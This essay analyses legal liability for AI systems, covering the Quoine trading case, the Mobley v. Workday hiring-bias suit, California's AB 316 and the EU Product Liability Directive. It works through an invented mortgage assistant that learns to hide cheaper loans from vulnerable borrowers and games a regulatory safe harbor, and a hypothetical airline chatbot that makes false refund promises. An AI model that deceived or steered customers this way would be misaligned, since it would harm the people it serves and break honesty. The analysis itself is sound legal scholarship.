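Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them do not agree to be bound by every obvious malfunction. He would have considered what any reasonable trader would have thought on seeing these trades in those circumstances. Boonen gave his own reaction the next morning in an email to Quoine headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority gave the email little weight because he wrote it after the trades. It also thought it artificial to ask how a person would have reacted, since the traders had chosen a system in which nobody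 reviewed trades before they went through.

Mance's result seems fairer, because B2C2 could have returned the bitcoin and been no worse off than before the breakdown. But the majority's rule is more predictable, which matters to people who trade thousands of times a day and need to know that completed trades are final.

### Whose knowledge counts when software learns

The majority limited its method to "deterministic" programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. It added that B2C2's program could do only what Boonen had programmed it to do. The case for examining the programmer's mind depends on this second property, which a trained model can lack even if it is deterministic. A neural network that has stopped learning and uses no randomness will give the same answer to the same question every time, but no programmer decided what the answer would be.

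Suppose B2C2 had instead trained a program to maximize profit in a simulated market where exchanges sometimes broke down. The program might learn to charge 10 bitcoin whenever orders ran short, because the only buyers then were victims of a malfunction. Boonen would not know about this strategy. Under the majority's test, B2C2 would probably keep the money, even though its software was exploiting the kind of mistake that the doctrine exists to correct. A trader who wrote the same strategy by hand would lose the case, so the test favors firms that rely more on training to devise their strategies.

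Menon's reasoning offers a partial answer. He wrote that a programmer need not foresee the details of a mistake, as long as the programmer had that type of mistake in mind. A firm that deliberately included breakdowns in its simulation might meet that test. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for a program that could "be said to have a mind of its own".

Mance's approach works better for learned behavior because it does not depend on anyone's earlier state of mind. But it works only when the error is obvious at a glance. Someone who read a single reply from the flattering assistant would not see a malfunction, because each reply looks like friendly service and the harm appears only in the pattern across many replies.

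### Why Workday may answer for its customers' hiring

Both of those companies were using their own programs, but Workday sells hiring software to other companies, which use it to sort job applicants. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. According to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025), he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's tools and received no offers. He sued Workday in 2023 for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

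Workday argued that it was not the plaintiff's prospective employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in Northern California let the case continue on the theory that Workday was its customers' agent. Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI Driven Hiring Tools* explains that the federal employment statutes count an employer's agent as an employer. Under that theory, the agent is Workday, not its software. Mukherjee and Chang point out that software cannot be a legal agent, because agency is a relationship between two legal persons who consent to it.

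Lin found it plausible that employers had delegated a traditional part of hiring to Workday, because its tools recommended some candidates and rejected others. On that reasoning, a vendor would not be an employer's agent if its spreadsheet only sorted applicants by rules the employer had entered. A vendor's responsibility therefore grows as its software takes over more of the decision. Air Canada, by contrast, had hoped that a program's independence would protect the company that used it.

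Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not alleged facts showing that Workday intended its tools to discriminate. Lin let the disparate impact claims proceed because they require no intent, so they could cover a program that had learned from past hiring decisions to prefer younger people.

Employers remain responsible too. Mukherjee and Chang describe *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, in which renters alleged that a tenant-screening score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The court refused to dismiss the housing discrimination claims against a landlord, reasoning that landlords cannot outsource their legal duties to a vendor. SafeRent later settled and agreed to five years of restrictions on its scoring of applicants who pay with housing vouchers. Without such rulings, an employer or landlord could blame the vendor for the score, while the vendor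 blamed its customer for relying on it.

### The state of the Workday case

In May 2025, Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 or over and invite them to join his age discrimination claim. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had earlier supported him, relying on now-deleted guidance about hiring software, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The federal government has since turned against disparate impact claims, but private plaintiffs can bring them without its support.

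Workday's most important legal argument in 2026 was that federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate impact claims. HR Dive reports that the company cited decisions to that effect by the full federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta. Those decisions do not bind courts in California, and Lin ruled against Workday. In July she refused to let the company appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday can still raise the argument after a final judgment, and winning on it could end the largest part of the case.

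Lin also kept the claims under California law because Workday is headquartered there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. Another 2026 ruling, described in Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, dismissed one plaintiff's claim of racial disparate impact but let plaintiffs argue that the software infers illness from signs such as medical leave. That allegation fits a program that learns, because it can find such a substitute for disability without anyone telling it to.

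These rulings decided only which claims could go forward. When Lin refused the appeal, no court had decided whether Workday's tools disadvantaged older, Black or disabled applicants, or whether Workday was an agent.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has turned the result in *Moffatt* into a statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Michael Lines cites this law against OpenAI, although he may have to show that it covers conversations from before it took effect.

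If a careless driver leaves a car unlocked and a thief later runs someone over with it, the driver may escape liability because the thief made an independent choice. Without the California statute, a developer might argue that its AI also made an independent choice. The statute rules out that argument, so the program's decision cannot break the causal link between the company and the injury.

Defendants may still present evidence on causation and foreseeability, and may argue that somebody else was partly at fault. A company sued for negligence can therefore argue that nobody could have predicted what the AI would do, even though it cannot use the defense that the AI acted by itself. Both arguments may rest on the same evidence about how the system learned. The statute prevents the autonomy defense from ending the case automatically, but it does not make a company pay for behavior that a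 careful developer would not have expected.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union has gone further for some injuries. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, and it expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a business.

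A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for harm that behavior causes. Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when the product was sold, but not if the defect came from software or updates under their control.

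They have another defense if no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is objective, so a company's own ignorance is not enough. The defense would rarely excuse a familiar kind of specification gaming, because researchers have published many examples and ways to test for them, but it might excuse a pattern that no known test could reveal. Member states may decide not to allow the defense.

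The directive also helps people who cannot inspect a model. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. This helps claimants when the manufacturer has run no tests and so has little to disclose.

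The directive's main limit is the kind of harm it covers. It compensates people for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or data not used for work. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so neither Moffatt nor Mobley could have used it. Someone might be able to use it if a flattering chatbot had drawn them into a psychotic episode.

That person would face one more obstacle, because the preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In *KRONE* (2021), decided under the old directive, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the columnist meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Chatbot makers can argue that their replies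 are also just information. Claimants can answer that a newspaper prints a fixed text, while a chatbot generates advice for one person and its training makes some kinds of advice more likely. Evidence of a pattern across many conversations would strengthen the claimants' argument.

### Three theories and a refund nobody authorized

Legal scholars have proposed several ways to hold companies liable without pretending that software has intentions. A variation on Air Canada's chatbot can test these proposals. Suppose two airlines tune their chatbots to raise the share of conversations that end without a request for a human agent. Both chatbots learn to promise refunds that the airlines do not give, because customers who expect money stop asking questions. The first airline never checks the answers against its policies. The second checks thousands of them but misses the problem, because its chatbot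 makes the false promise only to customers who mention both a death and a connecting flight.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose judging AI by objective standards of conduct. A court could require reasonable care, impose strict liability, or presume that people intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions. These standards apply to the companies and people who design and use the software, since software cannot be punished or deterred. The first airline would plainly lose under a standard of reasonable care. The second might win unless the court chose strict liability, which the theory also allows.

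Ayres and Balkin also argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. This argument helps more with the second airline. If a human agent had carelessly promised the refund, the airline would have to pay for the agent's negligence even if it had trained and supervised that agent well. With a chatbot there is no careless employee, so a careful airline could escape liability. A court could prevent that by treating the chatbot's promise as if an employee had made it. This approach works for jobs people already do, such as quoting fares, but less well for ranking a million résumés, because no human worker provides a standard for comparison.

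Mukherjee and Chang propose "operational agency", a way of organizing evidence that treats a system's goals as evidence of what its makers intended, its predictions as evidence of what they could foresee, and its safeguards as evidence of how much care they took. They apply it to a 2023 accident in which another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi from the company Cruise. The robotaxi hit the pedestrian, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and the car pulled over, dragging the trapped pedestrian about 20 feet. Nobody intended this, but competitors had designed their vehicles to stop after a crash, which suggests that Cruise could have done the same.

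Under this method, the first airline would be at fault for its lack of safeguards. The airline's objective is weaker evidence, because it shows that managers wanted fewer calls to staff, not that they wanted false promises. The second airline would probably not be liable. Mukherjee and Chang accept that result, saying that truly unforeseeable behavior involves no fault unless a flawed safety design enabled it.

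Their view of foreseeability could nevertheless be very broad. They suggest that a developer who trains a model on material describing a risk cannot later claim ignorance of it. A model trained on much of the internet has processed descriptions of almost every known danger, so their rule would make nearly everything foreseeable. Warnings in a system's own logs are better evidence, because they concern what that system was doing. But relying on them gives companies another reason to record less.

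Petrin would judge the company as a whole. He explains that in Canada and Britain, except in cases of strict liability, a company is traditionally liable only through the wrong of some human being. That makes it hard to hold the company liable when no single employee did anything wrong. Some American courts combine what several employees knew or did, and Petrin would build on that by requiring the organization itself to meet an objective standard of care. *Moffatt* is already close to this, since Rivers found Air Canada careless without identifying a careless person.

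Combining employees' knowledge would help if one engineer at the airline had noticed the refund promises and another knew that they broke its policy, but not if nobody had noticed them. Petrin acknowledges this gap, and another where a claim requires intent or knowledge that no person or company had. He considers both narrow, because harm can usually be traced to some failure in design, testing, warning or supervision. The first gap shrinks whenever researchers document another kind of failure, but it may not keep shrinking, because a more capable optimizer can find strategies that current tests miss.

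### The case against stricter liability

The simplest way to close these gaps is to make companies pay for all the harm their systems cause. The first objection is that this could stop them from offering software that does more good than harm. Suppose the second airline's chatbot handles a million conversations a year. Each saves the airline 40 cents and the customer time worth $1, for a total benefit of $1.4 million. Even though the airline takes reasonable care, one conversation in 1,000 costs a customer $600, or $600,000 in all. Under strict liability, the airline would pay $600,000 to save $400,000. It would shut down a useful chatbot unless it could charge customers for some of what they gain.

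The same calculation can favor strict liability. If each customer gained only 10 cents, the total benefit would be $500,000, less than the harm, but a careful airline liable only for negligence would keep the chatbot running. Steven Shavell argued more generally in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that both rules can encourage people to take care, but only strict liability gives them a reason to consider doing less of a harmful activity. The better rule depends on how much of the benefit goes to people other than the company, which differs between an airline chatbot and a feed that sells advertising.

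Petrin opposes general strict liability for AI for a related reason. Risks vary greatly by use, and a rule that suits a self-driving car may not suit a program that summarizes meetings. He would accept strict liability for particular applications, which seems sensible, especially where the people at risk have no dealings with the company and cannot protect themselves.

Insurance could make unpredictable losses easier to bear, but insurers depend on their customers not all having losses at once. If 1,000 companies each have an independent 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year, their insurer should expect to pay about $10 million and will rarely pay more than $20 million. If they all use the same model, a hidden flaw in it may instead create a 1% chance that they all have losses in the same year, for a total of $1 billion. The average cost is the same, but few insurers could survive paying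 $1 billion at once. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Without insurance, strict liability may bankrupt a small developer and still leave victims unpaid.

Developers also object to paying for harm from uses they cannot see. The company that trained the model behind an airline's chatbot may not know that the airline tunes it to end conversations. If the airline runs a downloaded copy on its own computers, the developer can neither monitor it nor switch it off. Making the developer pay for everything would also give the airline less reason to choose a better objective. Both the California statute and the EU directive partly address these concerns. California lets a defendant show that another party was at fault, and under the EU directive a company that substantially modifies a product outside the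 original manufacturer's control can become liable as a manufacturer.

The objection is weaker for a vendor that keeps running its own software, as Workday does. An employer with 50 applicants over 40 can hardly tell a discriminatory pattern from chance. A vendor that processes applications for thousands of employers has far more data to find one. The employer knows more about what the job requires and can decide how much to rely on the ranking. If courts hold each company responsible for what it could have measured and changed, Workday would have to test its rankings across all its customers, and each employer would have to justify the criteria it chose.

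## One mortgage assistant judged under all three bodies of law

A mortgage broker in California has to obey fiduciary, consumer protection and discrimination law, so one set of facts can show how the three differ. This section applies the real laws to an invented broker and its AI assistant, and all the figures about them are also invented.

### How the assistant learns to leave out cheaper loans

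The broker finds home loans for customers among lenders it regularly deals with. It buys an AI assistant from a developer, puts it on its website and promises that the assistant will search every lender for the customer's best loan. It then tunes the assistant on one proxy objective, commission per conversation.

Lender A pays the broker 1% of the amount borrowed, and lender B pays 1.2%. Every customer borrows $400,000, so the broker earns $4,000 from lender A or $4,800 from lender B. Lender B charges the borrower $1,500 more in fees, and the two loans are otherwise the same.

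Customers who see both loans choose lender A's. The assistant can leave that loan out, but customers who shop around may then find a better offer elsewhere.

| Customer | Loans shown | Chance of taking a loan | Average commission per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to shop around | Both | 50% | $2,000 |
| Likely to shop around | Only lender B's | 35% | $1,680 |
| Unlikely to shop around | Both | 50% | $2,000 |
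| Unlikely to shop around | Only lender B's | 48% | $2,304 |

Tuning therefore favors hiding the cheaper loan, but only from people who are unlikely to shop around. The assistant has only their messages to predict this from. In this case, people who write briefly and in imperfect English seldom ask for other options, so the assistant learns to steer them to lender B.

In the first year, 10,000 people take out loans through the assistant, and it leaves out the cheaper loan for 800 of them. Those 800 together pay $1.2 million more than they needed to. The broker receives $640,000 of that in extra commission, and lender B keeps the other $560,000. The 800 include 320 of the 2,000 borrowers of one national origin (16%) and 480 of the other 8,000 borrowers (6%). Nobody at the broker or the developer asked for this steering, so it is an unplanned conflict.

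### What the broker owes as a fiduciary

Section 2923.1 of the California Civil Code makes a mortgage broker the borrower's fiduciary and requires it to put the borrower's economic interest ahead of its own. The duty applies even if the broker is also acting for somebody else in the transaction. The broker therefore differs from the car dealers in *Hopcraft*, who owed their customers no loyalty when they arranged loans.

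California legislators were responding to payments that had much the same effect as lender B's. The California Legislature's *Bill Analysis* (2009) explains that lenders paid brokers a premium when borrowers accepted a higher interest rate than the best they qualified for, and that the premium rose with the rate.

A company that lends its own money does not owe this duty, but it can take on the duty through what it tells customers. In *Smith v. Home Loan Funding, Inc.*, Justice Gilbert (2011) warned companies that act as both lender and broker to be careful about this. According to the law firm Orrick (2011), a loan officer told Tonya Smith that he was a broker and would "shop the best loan" for her. She got an adjustable loan with a margin, the amount added to a market rate, of 3.85%. Mortgage Daily reports that an expert thought she should have qualified for 2.2%. The trial court found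 that the company had acted as her broker and breached its duty. A lender whose chatbot promises to search the market for the best loan could take on the same duty.

The broker's good faith would be a weak defense. Under California law, a fiduciary who gains an advantage by misleading a client can commit constructive fraud without intending to deceive. The assistant misled these borrowers by promising a full search and leaving out the cheapest result.

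Disgorgement, which takes away the gain, would cost the broker at least $640,000, assuming the borrowers knew the broker would earn an ordinary commission and agreed to it. A court as strict as the *Rukhadze* court would not let the broker subtract what it could have earned honestly, and might take the full $4,800 on each of the 800 loans, or $3.84 million. If the court took only the $640,000 and gave it to the borrowers, they would still be $560,000 short, because lender B has the rest. They could claim their losses instead, but normally not both the loss and the gain on the same loan.

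### The federal ban on steering

Federal law also regulates the incentive. The U.S. Code's *Residential mortgage loan origination*, a 2010 provision, prohibits paying a mortgage broker an amount that varies with any term of the loan except its size. Lenders A and B comply because each pays a fixed percentage whatever it charges the borrower. But the broker still earns more by sending people to lender B.

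The ban also covers what mortgage companies pay their own loan officers. In 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) accused RPM Mortgage of paying bonuses and higher commissions that encouraged its staff to steer people into costlier loans. RATA Associates' *CFPB Orders RPM Mortgage to Pay $19 Million for Steering Consumers* describes a proposed order for $18 million in redress, with penalties of $1 million each for the company and an individual. The hypothetical broker gave its assistant a similar incentive through a reward signal in training, but the ban does not cover that signal because it is not pay.

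The ban on steering is part of Regulation Z, the federal rules on consumer credit, and the CFPB's *Comment for 1026.36* gives the official interpretation. Steering means "advising, counseling, or otherwise influencing" a consumer to accept a loan, and it occurs only if the consumer actually takes the loan. A broker may not steer a consumer to a loan because it pays the broker more, unless the loan is in the consumer's interest. Whether it is depends on how it compares with the other loans that the broker could have obtained and for which the consumer probably qualified.

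In the CFPB's example, a customer qualifies for a loan at 7%, but the broker directs them to one at 7.5% from a lender that pays the broker more. This breaks the rule unless the more expensive loan has some advantage, such as no penalty for early repayment. Lender B's loan has no advantage.

The broker's best argument is that the rule forbids steering "based on the fact" that the broker would earn more, which sounds like a motive, and no employee had that motive. But the broker rewarded the assistant only for commission, so commission explains its choices better than it would explain most people's. The CFPB's example also depends only on the two loans and the two payments. A court would probably decide for the borrowers.

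Regulation Z has a safe harbor for brokers that show each customer suitable options from at least three lenders, including the loan with the lowest rate and the one with the lowest fees. If the broker programmed this as a fixed rule, the assistant could no longer leave out lender A's cheap loan. But if the broker kept tuning the assistant on commission, it might learn to describe that loan so unattractively that people chose lender B's. This specification gaming would satisfy the federal safe harbor but still breach the broker's duty of loyalty under California law.

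Rewarding every completed loan equally would work better. Given the chances in the table, the assistant would then earn the most reward by showing everybody both loans.

### What a consumer case would cost

Borrowers can sue the broker under the federal statute for their actual losses, which total $1.2 million at $1,500 each. The statute limits liability to the borrower's actual damages or three times the broker's total compensation on the loan, whichever is greater, plus legal costs. Three times the broker's $4,800 compensation is $14,400, so the limit would not reduce these claims.

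State prosecutors could also seek penalties. Breaking the federal rule is an unlawful business practice in California, and section 17206 of the California Business and Professions Code allows a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation. If each steered borrower counts as one violation, the maximum is $2 million. Section 17536 of the same code sets the same limit for false advertising, which would cover the promise to search every lender. State courts have allowed both penalties for the same conduct, so the maximum could double.

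The penalties matter because many firms expect never to be caught. If the broker only had to give up its $640,000 gain, steering would be profitable on average unless regulators caught it every time. If it had to pay $1.2 million to borrowers and $2 million in penalties, steering would lose money on average once the chance of being caught exceeded 20%.

### Why a common test for discrimination misses the gap

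The Fair Housing Act prohibits discrimination in housing finance based on national origin. Nothing suggests that anyone at the broker meant to treat one group worse, so members of that group would rely on disparate impact, which requires no proof of intent.

The broker might answer with the four-fifths rule, a guideline that federal agencies adopted for hiring in 1978. Under the rule, a gap is suspicious if one group's success rate is less than 80% of another's. The broker would count every borrower the assistant did not steer as a success, which gives rates of 84% for the smaller group and 94% for everybody else. Since 84 is about 89% of 94, the assistant passes, even though it steered members of the smaller group 2.7 times as often as everybody else.

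The rule works badly for rare harms because most people in every group escape them. An assistant could steer 24% of one group and 5% of another, almost five times the rate, and still pass. It makes more sense to compare the rates of harm and ask whether chance could explain the difference. The assistant steered 320 of the 2,000 borrowers. If national origin had made no difference, it would have steered about 160, and chance would rarely move that number by more than about 30.

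The borrowers would also have to show that a particular practice caused the gap. They could ask a court to let an expert test the assistant with pairs of customers who have identical finances, one writing in fluent English and the other in imperfect English. Earning commission is a legitimate aim, but the broker would struggle to show that it needs to hide cheaper loans to do so, because federal law forbids steering. The borrowers could propose the equal reward for every completed loan as a less discriminatory alternative.

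Federal regulators have become less willing to support such a claim. HUD (2023) affirmed in a regulation that the Fair Housing Act covers unjustified discriminatory effects regardless of intent, and HUD (2026) proposed to remove that regulation. The Supreme Court's decision in *Inclusive Communities* does not depend on the regulation, so private plaintiffs can still sue. They would have more trouble under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, the CFPB asserts in a rule in effect since July 21, 2026 that this Act does not cover disparate impact. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may disagree.

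Some states are moving the other way. The *September White Paper* (2026) from AFSA, a lenders' trade group, reports that Illinois and New Jersey have preserved or strengthened disparate impact liability in lending. Fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September promising to keep enforcing civil rights protections, according to NFHA (2026), a fair housing group.

The 320 steered members of the group lost $480,000. If the assistant had steered the group at the same 6% rate as everyone else, it would still have steered 120 members, so the disparity accounts for only 200 borrowers and $300,000. The broker would argue for the lower figure, although nobody could say which 200 borrowers would not have been steered at the 6% rate.

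Discrimination law alone could not protect borrowers either. If the assistant steered 16% of both groups, the disparate impact claim would fail because there would be no disparity, even though borrowers' total losses would double to $2.4 million.

### The same broker at three dates

Suppose the assistant steers people at a steady rate all year. On June 30 an analyst produces a dashboard that shows which loans customers were offered, which they qualified for, and how often the assistant steered each group. A mortgage company can get that last figure more easily than Meta could, because American mortgage applications ask about ethnicity, race and sex so that regulators can check for discrimination. Ethnicity is close enough to national origin to reveal this pattern.

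| Date | People steered so far | Extra commission | Borrowers' losses | Broker's likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 29, before any warning | 400 | $320,000 | $600,000 | Negligence, if a careful broker would have tested |
| June 30, when managers see the dashboard | 400 | $320,000 | $600,000 | The same, if they act at once |
| December 31, after six months of inaction | 800 | $640,000 | $1.2 million | Knowledge, for the last 400 people |

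On June 29 the broker already owes the money recoverable under fiduciary law and the steering rule. Negligence would also be fairly easy to prove. An employee who compared 50 random completed loans with the lenders' price lists would have had a 98% chance of finding at least one case where a cheaper loan had been left out. Reading only the conversations would have revealed much less, because they would not show that a loan was missing.

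Federal lending law excuses some unintentional errors, including computer malfunctions and programming errors, if the company maintained procedures reasonably adapted to avoid them. A broker that never tested its assistant would struggle to meet that condition. It might also struggle to argue that the steering was an error, since the assistant was raising the quantity the broker had chosen.

Once managers see the dashboard, the broker, as a fiduciary, has to tell customers about the conflict or end it. If the managers switch off the assistant that day and repay the 400 borrowers, a prosecutor would have little reason to seek large penalties. If the dashboard had shown only the missing loans, without the breakdown by group, the managers would have had notice of the steering but not of the disparity.

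By December 31, the broker's gain and the borrowers' losses have doubled, and the managers chose to allow the second half of both. In setting a penalty, California judges may consider how long the misconduct lasted, how persistent it was and whether it was willful. A judge might impose $250 for each of the first 400 borrowers and the maximum of $2,500 for each of the other 400, totaling $1.1 million. The later borrowers could also seek punitive damages for conscious disregard of their rights.

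The managers' inaction would change the discrimination case less. Under *Feeney*, it would not by itself prove disparate treatment, because they might have kept the assistant running only for the money.

### Dividing responsibility between developer, broker and borrower

A court trying to divide responsibility could ask who chose the objective, who could have measured the result, and who profited.

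| Question | Developer | Broker | Borrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the objective? | It supplied the tools for tuning | It chose commission per conversation | Had no say |
| Who could measure the result? | It could run general tests but not see the loans | It had the conversations and the lenders' prices | Could see only one conversation |
| Who profited? | It received a flat fee | It gained $640,000 | Lost $1,500 if steered |

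On these facts, the broker should pay for nearly all of the harm. The developer might share the blame if it knew its tuning tool tended to produce this kind of steering and gave no warning. Under California's AB 316, neither company can defend itself by arguing that the assistant acted autonomously, though each can still blame the other.

Suppose instead that the developer runs the assistant on its own servers for 200 brokers, makes commission per conversation the default objective and takes 10% of the commission. The developer has then helped choose the objective, has more data than any single broker and has received $64,000 of this broker's extra commission. It should give up that money and pay a substantial part of the losses. It might also count as a loan originator under Regulation Z, which covers companies paid for presenting loan terms selected to suit a consumer's finances.

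Any argument by the broker that the borrowers should have shopped around deserves little weight. Clients are entitled to rely on a fiduciary, and the assistant picked out these borrowers because they were unlikely to compare offers. Reducing their compensation for not shopping around would make it cheaper to exploit the customers who most need protection.

Lender B is a harder case. It kept $560,000, but it charged everyone the same fees, paid the same percentage commission on every loan and did not tune the assistant. It would probably keep the money unless it knew about the steering. If it had raised its commission because it expected brokers' software to respond, it would deserve part of the blame.

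### Whether the law rewards brokers that do not look

The last 400 borrowers cost the broker more because its managers had seen the dashboard. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise other brokers not to build a dashboard. Whether that is good advice depends on the penalties and the chance of being caught. The next table adds borrowers' losses to a penalty of $250 for each borrower the broker steered unknowingly and $2,500 for each it steered knowingly.

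| What the broker does | Extra commission | Payment if caught |
|---|---|---|
| Never looks | $640,000 | $1.4 million |
| Looks on June 30 and stops | $320,000 | $700,000 |
| Looks on June 30 and does nothing | $640,000 | $2.3 million |

A broker that is sure to be caught does best by checking for harm and stopping it. But if the chance of being caught is below about 46%, it makes more money on average by never checking. The real incentive not to check may be stronger, because a dashboard costs money to build and creates evidence that investigators could find.

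One answer is to treat a failure to test as seriously as knowledge. If a broker that never looked had to pay the full $2,500 for each borrower, its total would rise to $3.2 million, and avoiding the dashboard would make financial sense only if the chance of being caught were below about 13%. Florida's consumer law already comes close to this because it defines a willful violation broadly.

The older doctrine of willful blindness is narrower. As the Supreme Court described it in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), it applies to people who believe a fact is probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. That would cover a manager who canceled the dashboard after an engineer's warning, but not one who never thought about the problem.

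Another answer is a direct duty to test, like the one in the SEC's withdrawn proposal. It would let a regulator act before anyone had proved a loss. But a company may choose a test it expects to pass. This broker, for example, could run the four-fifths comparison every month and report no problems. A good rule would specify the result to measure, such as how often customers saw the cheapest loan they qualified for.

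Lawmakers can also protect companies that check for violations in good faith. Since 1996, the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act have kept the results of some voluntary tests confidential if the company takes appropriate steps to correct any violation it finds. But the regulations protect only tests that create new information, so an experiment with fictional customers could qualify. A dashboard built from existing loan records would not, even though it is one of the cheapest and most informative ways to find the pattern.

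Extending confidentiality to the dashboard would encourage brokers to build one, but it could also deprive borrowers of the evidence they need to recover their money. A fairer rule would let borrowers use the results but exempt the broker from penalties if it promptly stopped the steering and repaid them. Even then, some brokers would hesitate. Repaying the first 400 borrowers would cost $600,000, almost twice what the broker gained from them. A broker that expected never to be caught would still save money by keeping quiet, so regulators would need to run their own tests with fictional customers.

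### The three laws compared

The borrowers would probably bring all three kinds of claim together, but a borrower who recovers the $1,500 under one law cannot collect it again under another.

| | Fiduciary law | Consumer protection law | Discrimination law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | No intent to deceive | None for steering; willfulness can raise penalties | None for disparate impact; a discriminatory reason for disparate treatment |
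| Main things to prove | The broker owed loyalty and earned extra commission through an undisclosed conflict | The borrower took a costlier loan that paid the broker more, when a better one was available | A particular practice caused the gap between groups |
| Broker's main defenses | Informed consent | The loan was in the borrower's interest; the safe harbor; an honest error despite reasonable procedures | A legitimate need that no less discriminatory practice could meet |
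| Likely remedy | $640,000 in extra commission, or up to $3.84 million on the strictest view | $1.2 million in losses, plus up to $2 million in penalties for unlawful practices | $300,000 to $480,000 for the affected group, plus an order to change the practice |
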